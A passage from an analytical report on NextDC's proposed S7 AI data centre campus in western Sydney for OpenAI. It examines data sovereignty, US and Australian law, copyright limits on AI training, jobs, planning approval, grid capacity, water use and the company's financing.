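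Scroggie was more upbeat on the call. He said that early works, designs and the purchase of equipment with long delivery times were all in place, and that NextDC would start on S7 as soon as it had approval. Some preparation does seem to have happened, since the slides mention recovering about 90,000 cubic metres of fill across S4 and S7. The designs seem less likely to have been final, because the site had no contracted tenant.

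The December target was already in doubt by then. At the old pace of 18 months, NextDC would have had to start building by the end of June 2026 to finish anything by the end of 2027. With the nine-month method, it could start as late as about March 2027, but only if the method worked the first time and NextDC had both the approval and a customer by then.

In October NextDC paused every new data centre project "for the foreseeable future", as Ganglani (2026) reported in *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value*. Unless the pause is very short, no part of S7 will open in 2027.

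## What would Australia gain, and how sovereign would the computing be?

The companies and ministers behind S7 mainly promised Australia "sovereign" AI and jobs, but they did not define "sovereign" AI or say how many jobs there would be.

In this debate, "sovereign" has at least four meanings. It can mean that data stays in Australia, that an Australian company owns the building, that Australian law governs access to the data, or that Australians control the models and choose who may use the chips. S7 would satisfy the first two better than the last two.

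### Keeping data in Australia

Local storage is the easiest of these to deliver. A model running at Eastern Creek can answer a question without the data leaving the country. iTnews reported at the launch that the campus would let OpenAI give local customers assurances about how it governs their data. Those assurances depend on OpenAI's contracts as well as on the site, because data can still go overseas through backups, usage logs and checks for misuse.

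Customers have legal reasons to want local computing. Under the Privacy Act, an Australian organisation that sends personal information abroad usually remains responsible for what the recipient does with it. According to *Regulating the data centre boom*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, the next round of privacy reforms should tighten the rules on overseas disclosure, but the government has set no timetable.

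Australians don't need S7 for local hosting, though. Microsoft has 29 data centre sites in the country, according to *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success*, a page by Austrade, the federal trade and investment agency. Microsoft has offered some of OpenAI's models from Sydney since 2023, and S7 would add a lot of capacity to that service.

### Australian ownership and security law

NextDC is an Australian company, so S7 currently passes the ownership test, but that could change if NextDC brings in outside investors. When an analyst assumed in August 2026 that NextDC would keep 20% of the equity, Scroggie replied that 20% might be "one end of the spectrum" and that the company had not yet decided anything. The chips would probably belong to the tenant or its financiers. If they cost A$18 billion and the buildings A$7 billion, foreigners could own nearly three quarters of the campus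 by value even if NextDC kept every building.

NextDC also promised security standards "aligned to Australia's SOCI framework", a reference to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The Act covers a commercial data centre only if it serves governments or handles business-critical data for other critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals. The operator of a covered centre must tell the government who owns and controls the site, run a risk management programme and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. Ministers can issue directions, and the government can step in during a severe attack as a last resort.

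The Act does not require an Australian owner, although a foreign buyer of a covered site generally needs the Treasurer's approval under separate investment rules. "Aligned to" is also weaker than "subject to". A campus that only ran ChatGPT for the public might fall outside the Act. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wants to close that gap. Its *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026) proposes extending the Act to all large AI computing sites and requiring their operators to disclose ownership and supply chains.

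Federal agencies apply a further test, the Hosting Certification Framework, before they put sensitive data in a commercial facility. A provider can earn one of two certificates, Assured or Strategic. To earn Strategic, the higher one, it must let the government set conditions on its ownership and control. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses both hold Strategic certificates, so having one does not mean that a provider is Australian. The framework treats the building and the cloud service inside it separately, so certifying S7 would not clear OpenAI's service to handle sensitive government data.

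### The reach of American law

The main obstacle to sovereignty in the third sense is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It requires American communications and cloud providers that receive a valid order to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Having an Australian landlord would not change this, because the order would go to OpenAI, which holds the data.

The power has limits. US investigators normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of messages. Since January 2024, an agreement between Australia and the United States has let each country seek data on serious crimes directly from the other's providers, but orders under it may not target people in the other country. American authorities can still use their ordinary domestic powers. A provider can then ask a US court to cancel an order that conflicts with Australian law, if the customer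 is neither American nor living in the United States.

Customers can also reduce the risk by signing a contract that requires OpenAI to delete each question and answer immediately. OpenAI cannot hand over what it has not kept, so this removes most of the exposure. Encryption helps less than it does with ordinary storage, because the model has to process a readable question to answer it. The remaining legal risk is small for most companies but may be unacceptable to a defence department, and it exists wherever in Australia the computing is located.

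### Who would control the models?

S7 clearly fails the fourth test if OpenAI is the only tenant. OpenAI would own the models, decide when to change or withdraw them, and set the rules for using them. The US government could restrict the supply of chips or models through export controls. Local chips might keep a service running if the undersea cables failed, but only if OpenAI had designed the service to work without its American systems.

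OpenAI says it intends to be only "an initial offtaker", so NextDC could lease other halls to a company running open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate without the developer's continuing permission. In a submission on data centres, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE, 2026) set a stricter standard, calling for infrastructure, models and datasets that Australians own and manage. An Australian tenant with its own model could meet that standard at S7, but OpenAI could not.

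### The argument over foreign control

The case for the campus starts with sensitive work that Australians are reluctant to send overseas. OpenAI argued that S7 would supply the computing that government, business and research need for this work, and NextDC added defence and healthcare. The argument has some merit, because a hospital that must keep its records in the country benefits from a strong model in Sydney, even an American one. Australian regulators can also inspect a building in Eastern Creek, but not one in Texas.

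Ministers have made the broader claim that attracting such investment lets Australians shape the technology. This is harder to reconcile with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's warning, in a July 2026 speech, against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies" (reported in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). Hosting OpenAI's chips would give the government some leverage over the company but would not make Australia less dependent on it.

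Senator David Pocock, an independent, likens data centres to Australia's gas exports because foreign companies use local resources and take the profits home. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney finds the comparison too narrow, because AI also affects work, education and public debate. His article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty*, proposes public ownership stakes, real veto points for affected communities, and computing capacity reserved for schools, hospitals and start-ups.

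A public stake in the buildings would expose taxpayers to the risk of an empty campus without giving them any say over OpenAI's models. Reserved computing looks more useful. If S7 were full of Nvidia's GB300-generation chips, 5% of it would be about 13,000 chips. Either the government would have to pay for them, or the other tenants would through higher rents.

Electronic Frontiers Australia wants to bar the government from fast-tracking approvals of data centres above 30MW, less than a tenth of S7's size, until Parliament passes binding AI laws. The ban would hold back Australian-owned sites too, and Australians would keep using models hosted in other countries, where they have even less control. The group also wants a public register of the federal government's deals with AI companies, but this would not have covered OpenAI's memorandum with NextDC, which is between two companies.

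### From the National AI Plan to binding standards

The federal government released its National AI Plan three days before the memorandum. The plan stressed economic benefits, relied on existing laws instead of a standalone AI act, and included an AI Safety Institute, according to The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025). A large foreign-backed data centre suited that approach. Austrade presents the campus as part of the growth since the plan's launch. It also calls OpenAI "an anchor customer", which goes further than OpenAI's own statement of intent. The plan probably did not prompt the memorandum, because OpenAI had been lobbying ministers since May.

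In March 2026 the Australian Government set out what it wanted in return for its support in *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*. The expectations cover the national interest, energy, water, skills, and research, and federal regulators are to prioritise the proposals that best match them. The expectations created no new legal obligations, as Pinsent Masons noted in *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres*.

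S7 could meet the expectation on the national interest fairly easily. Operators are expected to consider data sovereignty, protect sensitive data and control access to their sites, but they don't have to be Australian or run Australian models. The expectation on research is more demanding. Under it, large computing providers should offer start-ups, researchers and charities access on favourable terms, and base engineers in Australia. OpenAI has opened a Sydney office and offers credits to start-ups, but its December package had nothing comparable for researchers.

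The government changed course in July, when ministers announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, with legislation planned for early 2027 and a new Office of AI to prepare the standards. A parliamentary committee whose remit included data sovereignty made more than 40 recommendations in November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of the recommendations is law yet. If NextDC restarts work on S7, it will probably have to plan for rules that Parliament has not yet passed.

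### Why the chips would run models but not train them

When Scroggie blamed unchanged rules in August for the absence of AI training in Australia, he almost certainly meant the rules on copyright. Training involves copying other people's work, which is usually an infringement under the Copyright Act 1968 if done without permission. Australia has no broad "fair use" defence like the American one, as the law firm Hamilton Locke explained in *No free pass for AI*. Its exceptions are for narrow purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting.

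Copyright applies country by country, so a company can train a model in the United States, where American law governs the copying, and then run it in Sydney. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court rejected the argument that an imported image generator was itself an illegal copy, because the model did not store the pictures used to train it. Allens' *Enforcing IP against AI training across borders* (2025) says the reasoning is particularly relevant to Australia because the two countries' copyright laws are similar. An Australian court could still disagree, but running an imported model is safer than training one in Australia.

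Copyright is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI could already train in Australia on material that it owns or licenses, and S7's location suits inference anyway. A proposed data centre hub in rural Queensland, part of which OpenAI's rival Anthropic plans to lease, is better evidence that copyright matters. The remote site would suit training, but Anthropic is likely to use it only to run models unless the law changes, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

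Whether Australia will change its copyright law for AI developers is strongly contested. *Creators first?* (Mallesons, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the government opened talks on paid licences and ruled out a "text and data mining" exception, which would have let developers copy works without permission or payment. By July 2026 AI companies were linking billions of dollars of data centre investment to a copyright exception, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Albanese responded that month that no company should train on Australian work unless the artist controls its use and price. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* (Morrow, 2026) described these protections as already legislated, but the government had only announced them.

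In September Pocock tabled leaked consultation papers that set out two options. Under the first, a company that had made deals with enough rights holders could train on all other Australian material that its creators had not "digitally protected". Under the second, collecting societies, which license music or text on behalf of many creators, would sell access to work across their field, including work by non-members. Creators who objected would have to opt out under either option.

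The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this the exception that the government had ruled out, with "an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes the first option, at least for creators outside the deals. The second option is closer to a licence, though many of the people it covers would not have agreed to it.

Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, reportedly told The Australian that the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training while the copyright barriers remain. Dean Ormston, who heads the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that his members would negotiate a price. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, made a similar point in November, saying that supermarkets deal with far more suppliers than AI companies would need to, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026).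 Sims also argued that AI companies want terms in Australia that they cannot get in the United States. That seems too strong, because two American judges found in 2025 that training on books was fair use on the facts before them, although Anthropic paid US$1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

The parliamentary committee's November report backed payment for creators, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Cedar News reported in *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) that the opposition Coalition supported a copyright change and the music industry still objected. Bansal (2026) reported in *AI is learning from creators' work* that a large plaintiff law firm was exploring a class action in December. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of rights holders' groups, pointed out in a letter to Albanese that the government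 had published no draft law by early November. O'Leary's condition concerned training, and existing law does not stop OpenAI from running its models at S7.

### How many jobs?

Scroggie spoke of "thousands of jobs" at the launch. OpenAI expected several years of construction to support "thousands of skilled and indirect jobs", and mentioned long-term technical and operational roles without saying how many. The NSW Government promised faster job growth but gave no number.

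Thousands of construction jobs are plausible. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and its legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that building a typical one takes about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction. Running one takes about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. The S7 plans can be counted as nine buildings, which would need about 450 people to run at that rate, or more if they are larger than Virginia's.

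NextDC's accounts allow a second check. Its costs of running facilities rose by A$11.3 million, or 17%, in FY26, which implies a total of about A$78 million. If all of that had been spent on staff at A$120,000 each, it would have paid for about 650 people, or 2.3 for every megawatt built. At the same ratio, S7 would employ about 1,200. This is close to the maximum for NextDC's own staff and contractors, because the costs also include maintenance, insurance and property, and bigger halls need fewer people per megawatt. The tenant's technicians would be extra. By either method, there would be hundreds or low thousands of permanent jobs, and probably hundreds.

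Staffing on a given night can be far lower. According to another iTnews headline, Microsoft had three staff at an Australian data centre campus when its Azure cloud service failed there.

The industry often uses a much bigger jobs figure. One operator claimed that data centres "underpin" 935,000 Australian jobs. That figure covers employment across the broader technology sector and seems to come from a 2024 report that the consultancy Mandala Partners wrote for five operators, including NextDC. The same report counted 9,600 jobs in operating data centres, about 1% of the larger figure.

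### What else would Australia earn?

The A$7 billion campus would account for 5% to 8% of the A$85 billion to A$135 billion in investment that the Clean Energy Finance Corporation expects Australian data centres to attract within a decade. Much of the full cost would go abroad, because chips would cost more than construction and most of the money for them would go to foreign suppliers. Local builders and electricians would earn part of the construction budget.

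Once open, S7 would have to earn more than A$700 million a year to meet NextDC's target return. That income would go to NextDC's lenders and owners, some of them foreign. Interest and depreciation would reduce the company tax on it, probably for many years. This is normal for a large property investment, but it makes the headline cost a poor measure of how much Australia would gain.

Using AI could bring larger gains. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, suggested in *Harnessing data and digital technology* that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, with considerable uncertainty. Most of that gain does not depend on where the chips are. The Commonwealth Bank, Canva and Atlassian were already using OpenAI's products before the memorandum. S7 could add to the gain only through work that would not happen without more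 computing in Australia, such as projects with data that cannot leave the country. Neither OpenAI nor NextDC has published an estimate of how much such work there is.

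## Can the site get planning approval, power and water?

S7 would need state approval and a very large grid connection before it could do any of that work. In August 2026 NextDC had no approval and had not announced a connection. NextDC will probably get approval if it keeps seeking it. Power is the harder problem, because the network around Eastern Creek has little spare capacity. Water is now the easiest of the three, because NextDC chose a cooling method that uses less water but more electricity.

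### Where the planning application stands

In New South Wales, the state decides on the largest projects, which it calls state significant development, and the local council only advises. The developer first asks the planning department which issues to study, then writes an environmental impact statement on matters such as noise, air quality, energy and water. The department publishes the statement, takes comments from residents, councils and government agencies, and lets the developer respond. Officials then assess the project and recommend a decision.

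S7 is near the start of this process. Oladimeji reported that NextDC submitted its plans in mid-March 2026. On 5 May the NSW Planning Portal listed the application at the first of eight stages, in which the department draws up its requirements. By July it had reached the second stage, in which NextDC prepares the impact statement, according to the technology news site BTW Media.

On the August results call, NextDC said S7 had been in the process for "considerable time". The formal application was then about five months old, but NextDC had agreed to buy the land 22 months before the call.

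S4's timeline gives an idea of how long the rest could take. The NSW Department of Planning and Environment issued its *Planning Secretary’s Environmental Assessment Requirements* (2023) for S4 on 27 October 2023. The department, by then renamed, published its *NEXTDC S4 Horsley Park (SSD-63741210) Assessment Report* (2025) about 26 months later. At the same pace, S7 would get its assessment in the third quarter of 2028.

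The state now promises faster planning decisions. *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper*, from the law firm Corrs, explains that projects which address new state guidelines can expect their list of requirements within two months and an assessment in 75 days. NextDC would still need time to write the impact statement. If it finished early in 2027 and the state kept its promise, the project could be approved by the middle of that year. NextDC need not stop the application while construction is paused, because approval would make the land more valuable even without a tenant.

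The NSW Government has also put S7 on a list of data centre projects it backs. This suggests that ministers want the project to go ahead, but it is not planning approval.

### Objections from residents and councils

Residents have not yet had a formal chance to object to S7, because public exhibition comes after the impact statement. In April 2026 the department asked Blacktown City Council for advice on the project. *Honeycomb Drive Eastern Creek NSW 2766*, an entry on the application-tracking website Planning Alerts, shows that the website emailed 21 people about the request and that nobody had commented.

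The council has opposed a project of similar size before, the 504MW Marsden Park data centre. NSW Planning Portal's *Marsden Park Data Centre* lists only four submissions on the proposal, two of them objections from Blacktown. The state approved it in November 2025, as Pollock (2025) reported in *NSW govt greenlights Southern Hemisphere's largest data centre*. Telecompaper's *AWS-linked Sydney data centre development approved at 235 MW* reports that in September 2026 the state approved another data centre in the same council area, at Glendenning, with a maximum demand of about 235MW. A Reuters review carried by RNZ (2025) found that the state had approved all ten data centres it had ruled on since widening its planning powers in 2021.

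Some nearby proposals have drawn more opposition. The NSW Planning Portal lists 79 submissions on the 1GW Mamre Road campus, and one objector complained of the "broader cumulative effect" of so many data centres in western Sydney. In submissions on the portal, Penrith-area residents raised concerns about water use during restrictions, air emissions, building height, battery fires and closeness to homes.

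The objection about cumulative effects applies strongly to S7, which would be close to S4 and several competitors' sites. NextDC cannot resolve it alone because it controls only its own buildings. The complaints about height and nearby homes are weaker at Eastern Creek, where NextDC plans two storeys and most neighbours are warehouses.

Opposition can also stop a project by persuading the developer rather than the state. Goodman scrapped plans for a data centre at Lane Cove, in Sydney's north, after a community backlash (Information Age, *Controversial Sydney data centre plan scrapped*, 2026). The state government's reply to objectors has mostly been about money. In *Nation-leading framework to harness NSW data centre investment*, planning minister Paul Scully promised that data centres would pay for the network upgrades they need, so that households and small businesses would not have to.

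### How much electricity S7 would use

If S7's computers ran constantly at 550MW, they would use about 4.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year (550MW × 8,760 hours). That is as much as 800,000 homes using 6 megawatt-hours each.

Transgrid, which runs the state's high-voltage network, put average demand in New South Wales at 7.5GW to 10GW, or 66TWh to 88TWh a year, in a letter to developers, *Update on network capacity for new large-scale loads in Western Sydney* (2026). S7's computers alone would add 5.5% to 7.3% to the state's consumption. With cooling and other overheads at the state's efficiency limit of 1.3, the site would use 6.3TWh a year, equal to roughly 7% to 10% of the state's consumption. In practice S7 would use less, because computers rarely all run at full power and the campus would open in phases.

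### Connecting to the grid

A site this large has to connect to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power across the state. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which allows thinner cables and loses less energy as heat. Delivering 715MW takes about 1,250 amps in each of three conductors at 330 kilovolts (kV), compared with about 37,500 amps at 11kV, a common voltage in local networks. A substation on the site then reduces the transmission voltage for the buildings.

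Connecting S4 to the grid involves two 330kV lines, each 2.6km long, and work at a substation, according to the NSW Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure. Two lines let a site keep running if one fails. S7 would probably need a similar connection. The "major electricity substation" NextDC mentioned when it bought the land is probably Transgrid's Sydney West.

Being near that substation is less of an advantage than it was in 2024. Transgrid has received enquiries for more than 10GW of new load within 12km of it since late 2024, according to W.Media's *Transgrid sets six tests for data centres seeking NSW grid capacity*. By June 2026, Transgrid had signed connection agreements for about 1.5GW of data centres in western Sydney. It said the existing network could carry them, but that its capacity would be largely exhausted beyond 2033.

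On 20 August, in *Update on network capacity and connection pathway for data centres* (2026), Transgrid told applicants that it could not offer capacity anywhere in the Sydney basin without upgrades to the network at the same time. A new substation at South Creek, more 330kV lines and equipment to steady the voltage could make up to 2GW available, and the data centres that needed the upgrades would pay for them. Transgrid's studies of western Sydney had arrived at 2.8GW, but only under several conditions.

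S7 would take about a third of the 2GW. Renew Economy, citing a government paper, reported that data centres across the state totalling 13GW were already in advanced talks about connecting to the grid. Transgrid expected the remaining Sydney capacity, including the 2GW, to be taken "within the coming months". It suggested that developers look at regions such as the Hunter and the Riverina, but this is little help to NextDC because it has already paid for land in Sydney.

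### Transgrid's capacity allocation policy

Developers often apply for more grid capacity than they use, or apply before they have a tenant. Transgrid's *Network Capacity Allocation Policy*, which took effect on 14 August 2026, is meant to reserve capacity for projects that are ready to build. It applies to new loads of 30MW or more that run through power electronics, as data centres do.

The developer gets a provisional allocation of capacity when it signs a connection agreement. To sign before the technical standards are final, it must supply a complete technical application and show "meaningful progress" on five other tests. It then has three months to pass all five, or it can lose the capacity.

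| What Transgrid requires | Where S7 stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planning approval for matching capacity | Early in the process |
| Construction contracts, or a signed agreement underwriting early works | Early works in place, by NextDC's account; new projects paused in October |
| Land | Bought |
| Orders for major grid equipment, or an agreement underwriting them | Long-lead purchases in place, by NextDC's account |
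| A parent company or bank guarantee, or board approval to build | None announced |
| A complete technical application | Not public |

The technical standards cover how the site responds when the grid is disturbed. If a brief dip in voltage made several large data centres switch to their own backup power at the same time, the sudden drop in demand could make the disturbance worse. A developer that signs early has six months to get its standards accepted.

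NextDC told investors in *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026) that Transgrid had confirmed in writing that the policy did not apply to S4, but it reported no such confirmation for S7. It also said that power arrangements were in place across its "contracted capacity", which excludes S7.

S7 therefore probably has no signed connection agreement and would have to meet the new tests. Transgrid does not name the customers behind its 1.5GW, so S7 could be one of them. But NextDC was trying to reassure investors about power that day and would have had good reason to mention a signed agreement.

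Because of the three-month limit, NextDC cannot safely sign for capacity at S7 until planning approval is close, and by then other developers may have taken all 2GW. The same tests could also help NextDC, because rivals that sign too early may have to give their capacity back.

### What governments want data centres to pay for

A data centre usually pays for its own connection, but all electricity users can share the cost of upgrades deeper in the network. The state and federal governments both want to change this.

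New South Wales published its guidelines and a consultation paper on 17 August 2026. The guidelines already set out what planners expect, but the ten network reforms in the paper are only proposals. Consultation closed on 14 September, and Corrs notes that the reforms depend on Parliament passing the Electricity Infrastructure Investment Amendment Bill 2026 and on regulations made under it. The table applies the main figures from Corrs to S7 at 612MW.

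| State proposal or guideline | What it would mean for S7 | Who would probably bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry bond of A$30,000 per MW, to deter speculative applications | A$18m | NextDC |
| Major upgrade fee of A$200,000 per MW in Sydney | A$122m | NextDC, recovering it through rent |
| Payment for reserved network capacity, used or not | Depends on the connection agreement | NextDC, unless the lease passes it on |
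| A 25% cut in grid demand for up to two hours when the grid is under stress | 153MW | Both |
| Contracts of at least 10 years for new renewable power, with storage | Depends on how much power they must cover | Mainly the tenant |

The bond and fee together are about 2% of the A$7 billion figure ministers gave for the campus. They would rise to about A$164 million if S7 needed a 715MW connection. NextDC would also have to pay for its own lines to the grid, but these costs would not stop a project that already had a tenant.

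Paying for reserved capacity is a bigger risk. If NextDC signed a connection agreement for S7 before OpenAI or another tenant signed a lease, it could owe network charges for years on power that nobody was using. But a tenant will want to know when the power will arrive before it commits. The proposal is fair to other electricity users, who would otherwise carry the risk, but it makes building ahead of demand more expensive.

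The temporary cut in demand would need the tenant's cooperation. OpenAI could move some requests to data centres elsewhere or delay non-urgent work. NextDC could also run part of the site on batteries or generators, although using diesel generators to help the grid would conflict with its environmental claims.

NextDC argued in August that obligations like these favour companies with "scale, funded balance sheets and mature energy capability". This is plausible when its competitors are small developers, but less so when they are Amazon or Microsoft, which can buy power on a much larger scale.

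### The national framework

Federal ministers have taken a similar approach, but they agree less about renewable power. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC, 2026), which makes the rules for the national electricity market, published a federal request for rules that would make data centres cover their share of network costs. Energy ministers had agreed on 8 May to pursue such changes.

The AEMC also advised the ministers on renewable power and firming (supply that covers periods without wind or sun). It recommended four changes to national energy law, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026). Queensland and the Northern Territory had opposed a national framework at a meeting on 28 July, and the other six jurisdictions had backed it, PV Tech reported in *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework*.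 The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, then warned that states could add stricter requirements but not weaken the national minimum.

Prime Minister Albanese made concessions on a renewable energy plan for data centres in late August. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reported that Queensland and the Northern Territory claimed victory after he met state and territory leaders. Hannam (2026), in *Queensland's satisfaction suggests Albanese may have caved on renewables-only approach*, interpreted the outcome similarly. By October, a regulator had suggested letting data centres build first and bring their renewable supply later. Williamson's *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (2026) reported that this could add A$40 billion to power bills.

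The compromise may not help S7 much because New South Wales has its own renewable requirement in its guidelines, and Bowen's warning left states free to set stricter rules. The state has said it may drop rules that national ones make unnecessary, but the federal government was not aiming to introduce its legislation until early 2027.

### Would the power be renewable?

Ministers promised new renewable power for S7 in December 2025, before NextDC had approached the market to buy any. Eight months later, NextDC told investors that customers might arrange "renewables and firming" themselves because these customers already buy energy around the world. S7 has no contracted customer, so it is very unlikely that anyone has bought renewable power for the site.

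Under such an agreement, the buyer promises to pay for the output of a new project, such as a wind farm, for ten years or more, which helps the developer borrow the money to build it. The Eastern Creek data centre would have no direct line to the project and would still draw whatever mix of power is on the grid at the time. At night in New South Wales, much of that power comes from coal.

The state's guidelines ask for at least 40% wind, and for storage that can supply at least a quarter of the generating capacity for four hours. Corrs does not say what share of consumption the contracts must cover. If S7 had to match all 6.3TWh of its consumption, it would need about 2.5GW of new wind and solar farms, assuming they produced 35% and 25% of their maximum output on average, respectively. The required storage would hold about 2.5GWh, enough to run the whole site for three and a half hours.

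S7 could therefore truthfully claim to have added as much renewable energy as it used over a year, even if it relied on other power stations on a windless winter night. This would be a real contribution, because the wind and solar farms might not exist otherwise, but S7 would not be running entirely on renewable power. Finding 2.5GW of new projects by the time a first phase opened would also be hard, which is why the build-first suggestion matters to developers.

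### Does the no-drinking-water claim hold up?

NextDC's promise that cooling would not need drinking water is more convincing now that the company plans to use fans instead of recycled water.

The saving is large. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 550MW entirely by evaporation would take about 20 million litres a day. Over a year at full load that comes to roughly 7 billion litres, twice the 3.5 billion that all of Sydney's data centres use now, according to The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?*

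Sydney Water, the government-owned utility, has projected that data centres could use 250 million litres a day by 2035, about a quarter of the city's drinking water. *Goodman Data Centre Under Pressure After Mass Public Submissions* (2026), an article on the local news site In the Cove, repeated that projection in May and reported that the utility had still not finished its planning policy for data centres. If more operators follow NextDC and cool with fans, data centres will use less water than projected, but more electricity than they otherwise would.

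NextDC has not yet given figures to support its promise. Kaye and Qiu found that the state requires the company to specify how much water S7 will use. As well as routine cooling, that figure should include drinking water for staff, water to fill the cooling loops, and any water sprayed on the outdoor coils on the hottest days, as some operators do. In western Sydney, the spraying would matter most because the city's own demand would be high at the same time.

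Recycled water could still return to the plans if someone built the pipeline. Scroggie told Kaye and Qiu that it had "real merit" and could reduce energy use. Kurt Dahl, who runs a recycled water company named in the planning documents as a possible supplier, urged governments to act quickly because operators were already making long-term choices between water and energy. Developers pay for pipes that directly serve their sites, according to W.Media's *NSW launches data centre consultation to manage energy, water impacts*, but no single data centre is likely to pay for a network that could serve a whole district. According to Infrastructure NSW, the state has asked its pricing regulator to review how much data centres should contribute to the cost of supplying water.

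Sydney Water did not answer Kaye and Qiu's question about NextDC's decision to end the recycled water talks. According to In the Cove, the utility said it would settle the servicing arrangements for S5, another NextDC site awaiting approval, in discussions after that site was approved. If it handles S7 the same way, the state could approve the campus before anyone has settled how to supply it with water.

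## Who would pay for the campus?

Planning approval and a grid connection would let NextDC build S7, but the company could not pay for it out of its own earnings. Even if the tenant or its financiers bought the chips, NextDC would have to pay for much of the rest before it received any rent.

### Sixty years of earnings

S4 and S7 together would cost about A$15 billion, according to an older estimate that Scroggie still considered reasonable in August 2026. On NextDC's results call that month, Eric Choi, an analyst at the brokerage Barrenjoey, assumed that A$10 billion of this would be debt.

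NextDC's Underlying EBITDA was A$248.8 million in FY26. At that rate, the company would need sixty years to earn A$15 billion, even if it paid no interest or tax. Earning the A$7.6 billion that How reported for S7 alone would take thirty years.

The project is also large compared with the company's value. Goodman and Digital Realty paid an average of A$9.22 a share for their 9.9% stake in November 2026, according to NextDC. At that price, NextDC's shares were worth about A$7.0 billion in total, the same as the ministers' figure for S7.

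### What NextDC has raised so far

Between August 2025 and July 2026, NextDC arranged A$9.75 billion of new capital, and it added A$1.1 billion of convertible notes in September. Much of the A$9.75 billion is loans that it has not yet drawn. NextDC could borrow A$8.7 billion from its senior lenders, including older loans and those it arranged in July, but it had drawn only A$1.6 billion by the end of June.

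Companies raise money in layers because investors differ in how much risk they will accept. If NextDC failed, its senior lenders would have the first claim on its remaining assets and its shareholders would have the last. Investors with later claims generally expect a higher return.

| Layer | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior debt | A$5.8bn | Part of A$8.7bn of loans from about 50 lenders, maturing between late 2029 and 2033 |
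| Subordinated notes | A$0.75bn | Due April 2030; 8.2% a year after hedging |
| Convertible notes (September 2026) | A$1.1bn | Due September 2031; 1.75% a year; holders may swap them for shares |
| Hybrid securities | A$1.7bn | 100-year term; 7.5% a year for five years, then 9.2% |
| New shares | A$1.5bn | Sold at A$12.70 each; no promised return |

NextDC's *Financial Covenants* (2026) explains two tests that its senior lenders apply every six months. Net senior debt must not exceed 60% of total assets, and a measure of earnings must be at least 1.5 times net interest. NextDC passed both tests in June, with results of 8.2% and 5.91 times.

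The second result depends heavily on contracts that are not yet producing income. Of the A$706.0 million of earnings in the calculation, A$444.0 million was the expected full-year contribution from customers who had signed but were not yet paying. The lenders allow this if billing is expected to start within 24 months. Without those contracts, earnings would have been 2.2 times interest. A memorandum, unlike a signed lease, adds nothing to earnings in this test.

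The low debt ratio also leaves out everything that ranks below senior debt. NextDC publishes a slightly different ratio, of net debt to net debt plus shareholders' equity. In June it was 11% without the subordinated notes and hybrids, and 29% with them.

The subordinated notes are an ordinary four-year loan from investors who agreed to rank behind the banks for repayment. NextDC's *A$750m Wholesale Notes Offer Successfully Priced and Allocated* (2026) gives the interest rate as 3.5 percentage points above a floating bank rate. NextDC has fixed the total rate at 8.2%, which comes to about A$62 million a year in interest.

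Hybrid securities fall between a loan and a share. La Caisse, a Québec investment group that manages Canadian pension money, committed to buy all A$1.7 billion of NextDC's. The securities pay a fixed rate, which The Motley Fool's *NEXTDC announces $1 billion hybrid securities offer and La Caisse backing* (2026) reported as 7.5%, rising to 9.2% after five years. But NextDC can postpone the payments and doesn't have to repay the principal for 100 years. La Caisse cannot convert the securities into shares. NextDC has issued A$1.0 billion and has until May 2027 to draw the other A$700 million.

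Selling new shares is the safest way for a company to raise money because it never has to repay it, but existing owners give up part of the business. In April, NextDC offered shareholders one new share for every 5.4 they held, at about 10% below the last market price. Seven months later, Goodman and Digital Realty paid A$9.22 a share. At that price, NextDC would have had to issue 38% more shares to raise the same amount.

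The convertible notes are cheap at 1.75%, but may only be so until September 2029. Holders accepted the low rate in return for the right to swap their notes for shares at A$16.695 each, a price reported in The Motley Fool's *NEXTDC secures $1.1bn in convertible notes for data centre growth* (2026). That is 81% above A$9.22. Holders can also demand their money back in September 2029, according to The Next Web's *NextDC raises A$1.1bn in convertible notes*. They probably will unless the share price recovers strongly, and NextDC would then have to find A$1.1 billion three months before the first of its senior loans matures.

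### Why S7 would need separate funding

NextDC raised this money mainly to build capacity that customers had already ordered. In April 2026, it planned to spend about A$1.5 billion on S4 by June 2027 and to develop S7 "in due course" (*Record Contracted Utilisation and A$2.2bn Capital Plan*). By November, it expected capital spending of A$4.5 billion to A$5.0 billion in FY27, most of it on existing contracts at four other sites.

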